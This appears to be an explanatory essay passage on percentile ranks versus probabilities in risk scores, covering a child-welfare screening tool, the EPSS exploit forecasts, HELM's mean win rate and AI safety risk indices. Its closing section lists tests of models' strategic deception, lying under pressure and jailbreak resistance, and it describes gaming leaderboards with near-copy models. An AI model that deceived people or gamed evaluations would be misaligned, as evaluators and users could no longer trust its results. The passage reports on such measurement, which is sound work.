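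Their second objection is to giving a whole family one score. In their example, the call is about a five-year-old who scores 5, and the child's siblings, aged 10 and 15, score 10 and 18. The family counts as high-risk because of the eldest child, who is not the alleged victim. When each child keeps a separate score, Black and non-Black families receive most scores at similar rates. When the family gets one label, 33 per cent of Black households are high-risk, compared with 20 per cent of others. Family size doesn't explain the gap, since Black households score higher on average than others with the same number of children.

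Gerchick and colleagues also note that the developers mostly tested the tool on individual children, although staff use it on whole families. When the tool is tested on families, it sometimes distinguishes higher-risk from lower-risk cases less well and produces more false positives.

Only the first of these objections is about ranks. If the county showed probabilities and still took the highest in each family, the eldest child would still determine the result. Taking the highest score also has some justification. County staff must assess every child on a call, and the county's documentation calls the choice of which child to list as the victim "somewhat arbitrary". The youngest child's score of 5 is clearly the wrong one to use for predicting whether any child in the home will need removal.

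The developers have at least partly conceded the point about twentieths. Several of them co-wrote *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018), which called the choice "not a principled decision", as quoted by Gerchick and colleagues. The ACLU asked the county for comment on the audit in January and February 2023 and had received none when it published.

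In other publications, the developers respond to different criticisms, including that the tool predicts what the agency will do rather than what will happen to children. Vaithianathan and colleagues checked the scores against hospital records and found that children on high-risk calls had 1.73 times the odds of a later injury and 1.46 times the odds of an abusive one. They used cancer as a placebo because a family's risk score shouldn't predict it. The association with cancer was not statistically significant across all children, which supports the tool, but non-Black children on high-risk calls had 1.68 times the odds of cancer, a significant difference. The scores may therefore partly reflect general ill health or how often families use the hospital.

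*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) finds that the tool reduced racial disparities in decisions to investigate, open a case and remove a child. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), a summary of an evaluation the county commissioned, also reports smaller differences between Black and white children after the tool and related policies were introduced. These findings are compatible with the gap of 33 to 20 per cent, because they compare decisions with earlier ones, while the audit compares two ways of presenting scores.

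The 2019 report also defends the tool's fairness with relative risks, which, like percentiles, don't show absolute risk. Black children with the high-risk flag were 3.1 times as likely to be removed as Black children without it, and the ratio for other children was 3.2. But two groups can have equal ratios and very different rates. The developers noted slight differences in the removal rates of flagged children, which suggested that the tool scored non-Black children too high relative to Black children.

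Staff don't simply follow the score. After a technical fault produced some wrong scores, researchers found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong. The county could still describe the score more accurately. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County's public web page, describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, whereas the version documented in 2019 gave a rank for the likelihood of removal.

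The county could also show the likelihood itself. In the second version, the boundaries between scores were set from the 2010–14 cases and didn't move with each new call, so each score corresponded to one range of predicted probabilities. A 20-row table could have converted a child's score into a removal rate, although the county would have had to keep checking those rates against more recent cases. A family's score would have needed a separate table, because the chance that at least one of several children will be removed can be higher than the chance for the highest-scoring child.

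## Probabilities and percentiles in cyber-security risk scores

The Allegheny tool showed staff a rank without the likelihood behind it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each published software flaw both a percentile and an estimated probability that attackers will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. The company Empirical Security generates the scores, and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, publishes them daily.

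### How EPSS makes a forecast

EPSS covers flaws that have a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number such as CVE-2026-5213. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), its inputs include the vendor, the flaw's age, keywords in its description, online mentions, published exploit code and ratings from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores severity from 0 to 10. EPSS uses XGBoost, a machine-learning method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to identify from past data which combinations of these features tend to precede attacks.

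The first version of EPSS used only 16 variables so that it could run in a spreadsheet, and the third used about 1,500 (Empirical Security, *Introducing EPSS v4*). The current version, v5, came out on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 flaws (Empirical Security, *EPSS V5 Is Here*).

FIRST's *The EPSS Model* defines a vulnerability as exploited when sensors such as decoy computers and intrusion detectors record an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. An EPSS score of 10 per cent is therefore the chance that a contributor's sensors somewhere record at least one attempt. This is an absolute figure for only one part of risk. It doesn't measure the chance of a breach at any particular company or the damage a breach would do.

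Data on recent attacks helps train the model but isn't an input to the daily forecast. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that companies sell this data, and daily scores that responded to it would reveal it for free. It adds that sensors miss many attacks, so a model that used recent attack data would score every flaw without a recorded attempt too low. FIRST therefore tells users who know that attackers are exploiting a flaw to rely on that knowledge instead of the score.

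### High percentiles with low probabilities

In *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*, the maintainers' guide to the two numbers, Romanosky and Jacobs report that a probability of 10 per cent was at about the 88th percentile in March 2022. If the forecasts were right, nine out of ten flaws with that score would have no recorded exploitation attempt in the next 30 days.

A flaw can have a high percentile rank but a below-average probability of exploitation. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), which describes the first version of the system, the mean forecast was 3.0 per cent, but the flaw at the 75th percentile had a forecast of 1.9 per cent. A few very high forecasts, up to 92.1 per cent, raised the mean.

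The figures for v5 set a ceiling on the probability at each percentile. Empirical Security says that random guessing would score about 0.025 on its performance measure. On the usual measure of this kind, random guessing scores the share of flaws that attackers exploit, which suggests a share of about 2.5 per cent. If the forecasts also average 2.5 per cent, the flaw at the 90th percentile can't have a probability above 25 per cent, because the tenth of flaws ranked above it would then be enough to push the average over 2.5. By the same reasoning, the flaw at the 75th percentile can't exceed 10 per cent. (In 2025 the company counted about 12,000 exploited flaws a month out of some 250,000, which would put the share near 5 per cent and roughly double both ceilings.)

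### What moves each number

As the list of flaws grows, percentiles change even when probabilities don't. A flaw at the 90th percentile of 318,000 has 31,800 flaws above it. If 100,000 new flaws join the list and all score lower, it rises to the 92nd percentile, although its probability is unchanged. Something like this may be happening now, since Empirical Security's *Research* page reports that disclosures more than tripled in 2026 while the number of exploited flaws did not rise as fast.

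A new model version can change the probabilities without changing any percentile, for example by doubling every probability. Recalibration, which adjusts forecasts to match observed frequencies, usually has this effect because it rescales the probabilities but keeps their order.

Real updates tend to change the order as well. On the day v5 came out, one flaw's probability rose from 0.04 to 0.71 per cent (cvelogic, *CVE-2026-5213*) and another's rose from 0.15 to 0.30 per cent (cvelogic, *CVE-2026-5877*). The first flaw moved from below the second to above it, which could have happened without any change to either flaw that day.

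Probabilities also depend on what the sensors record as an attack. Version 4 added evidence from malware and from detectors on individual computers. Empirical Security's post *EPSS* reports that the same probability threshold selected a different share of flaws in version 4 than in version 3, probably because of the new data. If a company fixes every flaw above 10 per cent, its workload can therefore change after an update even if attackers behave as before.

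### The maintainers' advice

Romanosky and Jacobs recommend giving the probability when there is room for only one number, and adding the percentile where possible, as in "15.3% (92nd)". They think the percentile helps people who would dismiss 10 per cent as small without realising that few flaws score so high. Anyone who recalculates percentiles for a subset, such as the flaws on one company's network, should say so, because a flaw's percentile in that subset can be quite different from its published one. The maintainers don't divide the scores into "high" and "low" bands, since any boundary would separate flaws with almost identical probabilities.

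Unlike percentiles, probabilities can be added up across flaws. If a laptop has 50 flaws with a 1 per cent probability each, the expected number that attackers will try to exploit is 0.5. If the flaws are independent, the chance of an attempt on at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 per cent. These figures cover attempts anywhere in the world, so the chance of an attack on that laptop is lower.

Percentiles are enough for a team with a fixed capacity, and FIRST cites research showing that most organisations can fix 10 to 15 per cent of their open flaws a month. But as with alerts for trucking companies, a percentile threshold selects the same share of flaws however dangerous the month is. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes a decision model for handling flaws. *EPSS Quantile Binning as an SSVC Amplifier*, one of its guides, uses the percentile to adjust the model's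 result, and a companion guide uses the probability as one of the model's inputs.

### Calibration, discrimination and two ways to score forecasts

If EPSS is well calibrated, attackers will exploit about 20 per cent of the flaws to which it gives a 20 per cent probability. If it discriminates well, the flaws they exploit will mostly have higher scores than the rest. Like FEMA's scores, the percentiles alone can be used to test discrimination but not calibration.

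Suppose one forecaster gives three flaws probabilities of exploitation of 1, 2 and 10 per cent, and another gives them 10, 20 and 100 per cent. Both rank the flaws in the same order, but the first expects 0.13 exploitations and the second expects 1.3.

Two standard measures treat this difference in opposite ways. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes:

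Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − y)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of exploited flaws that score above the threshold for action against the share of unexploited flaws that do, as a user lowers that threshold. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen exploited flaw has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The 70 per cent figure for Static-99R is a measure of this kind.

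To see how the measures differ, suppose there are 1,000 flaws of each of the three types, and attackers exploit 10, 20 and 100 of them respectively. The table adds a third forecaster, who gives every flaw the overall average.

| | 1%, 2%, 10% | 10%, 20%, 100% | 4.3% for every flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected exploitations | 130 | 1,300 | 130 |
| Actual exploitations | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Brier score | 0.040 | 0.323 | 0.041 |
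| Area under the ROC curve | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Converting probabilities to ranks doesn't change the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on order. The area is 0.74 for both of the first two forecasters, even though one expects ten times too many exploitations. The Brier score can't be calculated from ranks alone, because it uses the probabilities themselves. It is much worse for the exaggerated forecasts, but nearly the same for the first forecaster and the third, who can't tell which flaws are more likely to be exploited. When events are rare, most of the squared error comes from chance, so a forecaster with poor discrimination can still get a good Brier score.

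Someone who misread EPSS percentiles as probabilities would make an even larger error than the second forecaster. Percentiles average about 50, so this reader would expect about 159,000 of 318,000 flaws to be exploited in a month, compared with about 8,000 at the 2.5 per cent rate.

### How well EPSS performs

The maintainers mostly report how well EPSS sorts flaws. They measure effort (the share of all flaws that a rule selects for repair), coverage (the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects), and efficiency (the share of selected flaws that attackers go on to exploit). They compare EPSS with a common rule of fixing every flaw with a CVSS severity of 7 or more.

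| Test | Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Severity of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| October 2023 | EPSS of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| Version 4, 2025 | Severity of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| Version 4, 2025 | EPSS, with about the same coverage | 6% | About 75% | 47% |

In the 2023 test, the EPSS rule selected 3,735 flaws, compared with 80,024 for the CVSS rule, but it missed 1,417 of the 3,852 that attackers exploited. The 2025 comparison is clearer because the two rules had roughly equal coverage, and EPSS needed about an eighth of the effort. However, CVSS is a weak baseline because it measures severity and isn't meant to predict attacks.

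*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports an "area under the curve" of 0.78 for version 3, compared with 0.43 for version 2 and 0.30 for version 1. The curve is probably the precision-recall curve, which plots efficiency against coverage. It is almost certainly not the ROC curve, on which the two earlier versions would be worse than guessing. The area under either curve depends only on the order of the scores, but random guessing scores the base rate on the precision-recall curve and 0.5 on the ROC curve. Empirical Security's figures for version 5 fit the same pattern, with a rise from 0.514 for version 4 to 0.633 for version 5 on the same data, a 23 per cent improvement. All these results would be the same if EPSS published only percentiles.

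There is less evidence on calibration. The 2019 paper groups forecasts by size and plots them against the share of flaws exploited in each group. It finds the first version fairly well calibrated, with results generally inside the 95 per cent confidence interval. The 2023 paper has a similar plot for version 3. Empirical Security says it refined the calibration for version 5, but its announcement gives no figure for the result.

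In *Probability and Prediction*, Empirical Security argues that critics are wrong to say EPSS failed because one flaw with a low score was exploited. No single event can refute a probability, the company says, but a large set of forecasts can be wrong as a whole. This reasoning is sound, and it means the company's own claims also need figures for the whole set of forecasts.

Calibration is easy to break without changing any ranks. Empirical Security's *Risk Model Slop* criticises vendors for adjusting EPSS scores with their own data and still presenting them as probabilities. If a vendor doubles every score and caps the results at 100 per cent, a flaw with a 20 per cent chance of exploitation will show 40 per cent, but scores that started below 50 per cent will stay in the same order. The arithmetic is right, though the company has an interest in the complaint because it sells models trained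 on customers' own data as the alternative.

### Criticism from outside the modelling team

The most detailed criticism is a CERT/CC (2022) post about version 2 by a member of FIRST's EPSS group who had no access to the model's code or data. The author accepts that EPSS produces genuine probabilities but disputes which event they describe. As far as the author could tell, a flaw counted as "exploited in the wild" at the time only if an intrusion detector had recognised an attempt to exploit it on a network belonging to a customer of one of two security companies. Only about 10 per cent of flaws had a signature that such detectors could recognise, so attacks on the rest could not count.

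EPSS could then be well calibrated for those customers and badly wrong for a hospital or a factory. The post notes that flaws in internet-connected devices fairly consistently received low scores, even when attackers were known to be using them. Percentiles would not have helped, since they rank the same probabilities. The malware and endpoint evidence in version 4 partly answers this objection. The data and code are still closed, so outsiders can download the scores but can't check them against the maintainers' record of attacks. CERT/CC advises organisations to test EPSS in their own environments.

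Another complaint is that scores rise too late. *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, a study by the company Nucleus Security, covers 22 of the 122 flaws that the US government added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities between October 2025 and March 2026. It reports that scores moved 121 times more after a flaw entered the catalogue than before. Some of this difference is expected, because the catalogue is one of the model's inputs. The sample is also small and contains only flaws that attackers exploited, so it can't show whether the forecasts were calibrated. The findings still give defenders good reason not to wait for a rising score.

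### Bitsight's grades for organisations

Bitsight, a company that rates the security of other organisations, uses percentiles at an earlier stage. Bitsight's *Normalization* explains how it grades each "risk vector", such as botnet infections or open ports. It adds up the weighted findings against an organisation and divides by a measure of size, such as the number of employees or the number of findings. It then ranks this raw score against all the organisations it rates, across every industry and country, and converts the percentile to a letter from A to F. (It leaves some organisations out of the ranking, including cloud and telecommunications providers, whose customers cause many of the problems on their networks.)

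Bitsight adjusts for an organisation's size, and assumes 100 employees when it doesn't know the number. A company with 1,000 employees would then look ten times worse on botnet infections than it should.

EPSS publishes the probability that it ranks, whereas Bitsight ranks the number of findings per employee or per record, which isn't a probability. A Bitsight grade, like a trucking company's percentile, doesn't show improvement shared by all organisations. An insurer could still test the grades for discrimination, meaning whether organisations with worse grades suffer more breaches. To set a premium, it would also need to measure the breach rate for each grade, and keep measuring it as the rated organisations improved or declined.

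## Rank-based scoring of language models on the HELM leaderboard

Researchers compare language models on many tests, from medical exams to translation, whose results are in units that are hard to combine. HELM, a Stanford University project that tests language models and publishes leaderboards, first handled this by averaging each model's standing among the other models across the tests. It has since dropped that method, partly because of problems that also affect other rank-based indices.

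Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) introduced HELM in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. The original version measured bias and toxicity as well as accuracy, but HELM has mainly measured capability, and its lighter 2023 edition measured only capability. A leaderboard of safety tests could use the same arithmetic and would have the same problems. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which runs HELM, put the software into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

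### Mean win rate as an average of percentile ranks

HELM's original headline score was the mean win rate. On each test, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats, and the mean win rate averages this over all the tests. With n models and k tests, it is

mean win rate = (1/k) × Σ b/(n − 1)

where b is the number of models beaten on a given test. A model that beats b others has rank b + 1, counting from the worst, so b/(n − 1) equals (r − 1)/(n − 1), the usual formula for a percentile rank. The mean win rate is therefore an average of percentile ranks, and a clear case of input ranking. Only outright wins count, so tied models get the lower percentile, as they do in the technical note to CDC's vulnerability index.

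The number b is also the model's score on that test under Borda's voting rule, with tests as voters and models as candidates. Suppose a model competes against nine others on four tests and beats 9, 6, 3 and 0 of them. It has 18 of a possible 36 Borda points, so its mean win rate is 0.5. If every model has taken every test, each model's points are divided by the same total, so Borda points and mean win rate rank the models in the same order.

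In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) preferred win rates to a plain average because their tests used several measures, including the share of exact answers and the overlap between a model's words and a reference text. They thought that averaging different measures was "dubious semantically", whereas win rates need no common unit. They acknowledge that nobody can interpret a mean win rate without knowing which other models are in the comparison.

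Like other scores built from percentile ranks, the mean win rate does not show a model's absolute performance. A model with a mean win rate of 0.9 might answer 30 per cent of the questions correctly, or 95 per cent.

### How smaller versions of a model help the largest

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, analysed the results of 37 models on HELM's 16 core tests. The top two, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether a weaker model, Cohere Medium, was in the comparison.

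The researchers trace this to a general feature of mean win rates, which they illustrate with invented scores. In the table, model X scores 10 on all three tests, while Y scores 12, 12 and 8. X's developer then adds a smaller version that scores 9 on every test, and then another that scores 8.5.

| Model | Mean score | Mean win rate, X and Y only | With one smaller version of X | With two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
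| X (10, 10, 10) | 10.0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Y (12, 12, 8) | 10.7 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

X beats its smaller versions on all three tests, so each one added to the leaderboard gives X three more wins. Each gives Y only two, because every version of X beats Y on the third test. Adding one smaller version ties X with Y, and adding a second puts X ahead. With ten, X's mean win rate would be 0.94, although neither X nor Y would have changed.

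Developers often create this situation unintentionally by releasing a model in several sizes. Models from one family have similar training and so tend to have similar strengths, with the largest version best at nearly everything. In HELM's later results, among models of known size, larger models beat smaller ones from the same family on every test, with one exception in the Llama family.

Perlitz and colleagues describe how a developer could also deliberately raise a model's rank-based score by submitting many near-copies of it, each with one wrong sentence added per test, so that the original beats them all. They don't expect anyone to try this, but they think a benchmark should reward only better results.

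Developers can also game a leaderboard by training a model specifically for some of the tests, though this takes more work than submitting near-copies. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), by Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, proves that this kind of manipulation is NP-hard under mean win rate, which means that no known method can quickly find the best plan in every large case. The result does not protect against near-copies, which a developer can submit without working out which tests to target.

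The swap between davinci2 and Cohere XXL is weaker evidence against HELM than it may seem. If all results are complete, adding one model to a list of 36 can reverse only a lead of less than 3 percentage points, so the top two must have been almost level. Perlitz and colleagues also found that HELM could not reliably separate its best models. The more serious problem is that adding several models at once, as may happen with a model family, can reverse a larger lead.

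HELM also averaged a model's win rates over only the tests it had taken, so a model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 could raise its average from 0.6 to 0.9 by not reporting the third, and pass a model with 0.8 on all three. An average of raw scores has the same weakness if it skips missing tests.

### HELM's change to mean scores

In March 2025, HELM switched from the mean win rate to averaging the scores themselves. Xu, Mai and Liang give two reasons in *HELM Capabilities*: the mean win rate depends on which models are in the comparison, and it is sensitive to small changes in test scores that reverse ranks.

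The new leaderboard started with 22 models and five tests. Suppose a model's score on one test falls by 1 percentage point and six closely bunched models overtake it. Its mean win rate falls by 6/(21 × 5), or 5.7 percentage points, while its mean score falls by 0.2 percentage points.

Four of the five tests already produced a score between 0 and 1. The fifth, WildBench, a test of conversation, used a scale from 1 to 10, which HELM converted with the formula (score − 1)/9. The limits in this formula are the ends of the marking scale, instead of the best and worst results observed, as in min-max scaling. New models therefore can't change the scores of existing ones, and the average rises when models improve generally. Stanford CRFM also reported mean scores on its later leaderboard for Arabic.

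The new method still requires a judgement about how much each test should count. Every test has the same formal weight, but a test with widely spread scores has more influence on the ranking. If most models scored between 7 and 8 on WildBench, for example, their converted scores would lie between 0.67 and 0.78, and the test would do little to separate them.

In the first results, Gemini 2.0 Flash came top with a mean score of 0.679, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. Xu and colleagues attribute Gemini's position mainly to its high score on Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad-level mathematics. Claude had the best score on two of the other tests, and Gemini on none of them. A list of ranks would have hidden the size of the gap between their means, 0.005, which is equivalent to about 25 questions out of 1,000 on a single test.

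### What Arrow's theorem rules out

HELM's trouble with newcomers is an example of a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in 1951. He asked whether any rule could turn several people's rankings into one collective ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five, which translate into benchmark terms as follows:

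- The rule works for every combination of rankings that the tests could produce.
- The result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every test places one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- No single test decides the overall order whatever the other tests show.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how each test orders those two.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are at least three models and two tests. Mean win rate breaks the last condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the example above, X and Y stayed in the same order on every test, but their overall order changed.

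Pairwise majority, which places one model above another if it ranks higher on more of the tests, meets the last condition but can violate the second. Suppose three tests rank three models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A ranks above B on two of the three tests, B above C on two, and C above A on two. These comparisons form a cycle, so they don't give an overall ranking.

The theorem implies that any rule will fail for some possible set of rankings, but real tests may not produce such rankings, so it does not show that every rank-based leaderboard is unstable in practice. For example, if one model beats another on every test, adding a new model cannot reverse their order under mean win rate.

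Arrow's theorem also does not apply to methods that use the size of the differences between scores. Arrow excluded this information because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's strength of preference to another's. This reason is less persuasive for two tests that are both scored by the share of questions answered correctly, although an extra point may be much harder to gain on one than on the other.

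Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues that the independence condition is unjustifiably strong and that the impossibility disappears under a suitably modified version. One can defend Borda's rule on similar grounds, since the number of models ranked between two others may roughly indicate how far apart they are. But this defence fails when a developer adds versions of its own model that rank between the two.

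### The trade-off between variety and stability

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how easily irrelevant changes can alter real leaderboards. They studied eleven "ordinal" benchmarks, which combine win rates, and seven "cardinal" ones, which average scores. Three of the ordinal benchmarks came from HELM and seven from its counterpart for image generators, HEIM.

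Their measure of diversity is the extent to which tests disagree about the order of models:

diversity = 1 − 12S/(k²(n³ − n))

Each model's total is the sum of its ranks over the k tests, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If all tests rank the models in the same order, the totals are as far apart as possible and diversity is 0. If the rankings are random, the totals are nearly equal and diversity is close to 1.

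Sensitivity is how much an irrelevant change can alter the final ranking. For the ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt took the top 20 per cent of models and searched for the set of weaker models that would rearrange them most. They report the share of pairs that change order, and the largest change in any model's rank as a share of the largest possible change.

In more than half of the ordinal benchmarks, some model moved at least half the possible distance. In one HEIM benchmark for the aesthetic quality of images, 40 per cent of pairs changed order. These proportions describe small groups. The top 20 per cent of HEIM's 26 models was about five, so half the possible distance was two places. The newcomers were also chosen to be as disruptive as possible, which is a fair test of what a manipulator could do but exaggerates the effect of ordinary releases.

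For the cardinal benchmarks, they simulated replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This doesn't change the expected order of models on that test, but it shrinks the gaps between them and so reduces the test's influence on the average. Suppose model X scores 80 and 40 per cent on two tests and model Y scores 60 and 55. X leads by 60 to 57.5 on average. If the first test has four options per question and half its answer key becomes random, X's score on it falls to 52.5 and Y's to 42.5. Y now leads by 48.75 to 46.25 on average. Their mean win rates would not change, because each model still wins one test.

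The table gives results for three of the cardinal benchmarks. GLUE and SuperGLUE test language understanding, and the Open LLM Leaderboard covers more varied skills.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of pairs reversed | Largest move, as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the noise reversed the order of more than half of all pairs of models and moved one model about 85 places out of 100. These effects were so large partly because Zhang and Hardt used only the top 100 of the leaderboard's thousands of models, and those 100 probably had similar scores. They also let noise replace about 99 per cent of a test's answers, which is almost the same as removing the test. Even when they kept at least half of the answers on each test, one model could move 45 per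 cent of the possible distance.

More diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. The correlation, calculated using the share of reversed pairs, was 0.96 for cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 for ordinal ones. Some link is unavoidable, because if every test gives the same order, neither a new model nor a change in a test's influence can alter the result. Adding tests of different skills, which is usually the point of a benchmark with many tests, therefore makes the overall order depend more on how the scores are combined.

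Under mean win rate, adding new models can reverse the order of existing ones, but rescaling a test can't. A mean score keeps the order fixed when models are added, though rescaling a test can reverse it. HELM's change to a mean score makes sense for a leaderboard that keeps adding models, because the designers can fix each test's scale in advance but can't control which models developers will release.

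### When rankings can be combined consistently

Zhang and Hardt say that Arrow's theorem applies directly to HELM. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Beyond Arrow*, because the theorem assumes that every combination of rankings can occur. Real measurements tend to follow patterns, and some patterns ensure that pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking.

They apply this to different measurements from a single test, such as accuracy, speed and answer length, instead of to results from different tests. They treat each measurement as a vote that ranks the models. Any one of three conditions is sufficient, though the first two also require an odd number of measurements.

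- Single-peaked rankings: the models can stand in a line such that each measurement has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side.
- Group-separable rankings: any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and each measurement places one group entirely above the other. The measurements may disagree about which group is better.
- Distance-restricted rankings: any two measurements disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

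On questions about human ageing, for example, the rankings of three OpenAI models were single-peaked. GPT-4-1106-Preview was the most accurate, GPT-3.5-Turbo was the fastest, and GPT-4-0613 gave the shortest answers. GPT-4-0613 was second on the other two measurements, so with each measurement counted as one vote, it beat each rival two to one. Because the vote depends only on rank order, a model that is slightly faster and gives slightly shorter answers than another would win even if it were far less accurate.

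Gordienko and colleagues tested the conditions on HELM's results for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. In 46.5 per cent of the 3,486 combinations of models and measurements they tried, at least one of the conditions held in every subject. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 93.65 per cent of individual cases, compared with 66.64 per cent for random rankings.

These encouraging figures come from tests that were fairly easy to pass. Sixty of the 83 sets contained only three to five models, and cycles become more likely as the number of models grows. Four of the six measurements were also slightly different ways of counting correct answers. Pairwise majority was always consistent with three of these, but with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency it was consistent in 80.84 per cent of cases, and the rankings were single-peaked in only 39.79 per cent.

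A model's mean win rate can still change when another model is added, a problem the paper doesn't solve. In one history subject, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and length. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude fell from third place to fifth, behind two models it had previously outranked. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

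They advise checking for consistency before publishing a ranking. If pairwise majority produces a cycle, they suggest looking for a model that beats every other and, if there is none, publishing a shortlist of models that each beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning problems, only four met one of the three conditions, but 40 gave a consistent ranking. Another 21 had a model that beat every other, and 18 of the remaining 19 produced a shortlist smaller than the full list.

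## Risk indices for AI models

HELM now averages test scores instead of ranks, and the main risk indices for AI models also start from scores. Their publishers average the results of safety tests, combine them with measures of capability, or turn them into grades. With a plain average, adding a new model can't reverse the order of two existing ones, which could happen under mean win rate. But an average of test scores doesn't measure absolute risk, even when it looks like a percentage.

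### The Center for AI Safety's average of six tests

In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a US research non-profit, launched a Risk Index that averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the tests:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set) | Usefulness in answering biology questions that could serve medicine or weapons |
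| Agent Red Teaming | Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards |
| Humanity's Last Exam (miscalibration) | Overconfidence on difficult academic questions |
| MASK | How easily pressure leads a model to give deliberately false answers |
| Machiavelli | Strategic deception in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | Intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games |

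Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came first, with a score of 33.6. This is not a 33.6 per cent chance of causing harm, because a probability has to refer to an event, as an EPSS score refers to a recorded attack within 30 days. The six tests have no event in common. The miscalibration test measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, so it doesn't count events.

The average also doesn't show how a model scored on each test. One model could average 33.6 by scoring 33.6 on all six tests, and another by scoring 100 on one and about 20 on the other five. If the 100 were for help with dangerous biology, most people would consider the second model far more worrying.

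A low score can come from good safeguards or from a lack of ability. On the biology test, a model that could answer but refuses is as useless to an attacker as a model that can't answer. Scoring them alike is reasonable as long as the safeguards stay in place. If someone removes the safeguards, which is easier when the developer has published the model's weights, only the model that lacks the ability remains harmless.

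The same newsletter reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth but doesn't give its score. Gemini could have been 2 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 or 30, so readers can't tell how large the gap is, even though the index records it.

As on HELM's leaderboard, tests with widely spread scores have more influence on the order, even though each test has the same weight. If models score between 10 and 70 on one of the six tests and between 40 and 46 on another, moving from the worst score to the best improves a model's average by 10 points on the first test but only 1 on the second. A test's difficulty alone doesn't affect the order, because if every model does about equally badly, all the averages get worse by about the same amount.

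*DeepSight* (2026), which presents a toolkit for safety testing, ranks 14 models by their average score across nine kinds of risk. The best and worst averages are only about 13 percentage points apart. Kimi-K2-Thinking has the best average but the worst score for manipulation, while GLM-4.5-Air comes last overall but first on one of the nine risks. Because an average can conceal such differences, anyone worried about a particular risk would do better to look at the score for that risk.

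### Concordia AI's record values

A weak model that complies with a harmful request may do less damage than a strong one that usually refuses. Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, therefore combines capability scores and safety scores in its Risk Index. Its monitoring platform covers models from 15 developers and gives separate indices for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

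In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI found that the highest value on record had risen over the past year in all four domains, by 17 per cent for chemical risks, 31 per cent for cyber offence, 38 per cent for biological risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. Percentile ranks would not have shown these increases, because the riskiest model ranks first in both years.

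A 50 per cent increase in the index doesn't mean that harm has become 50 per cent more likely, because percentage changes make sense only on a ratio scale, where zero means no risk. If a model with no risk would score 10, a rise in the score from 20 to 30 is really an increase of 100 per cent.

A record also can't fall, so it can't show improvement. Concordia AI found that the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families became riskier in three of the domains and then safer again, while the GPT and Claude families stayed at a low level of risk. A single risky release can set a record even if most developers are making their models safer.

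The separate scores are more informative about causes. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. The best score on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, rose from 25 to 40 in a year.

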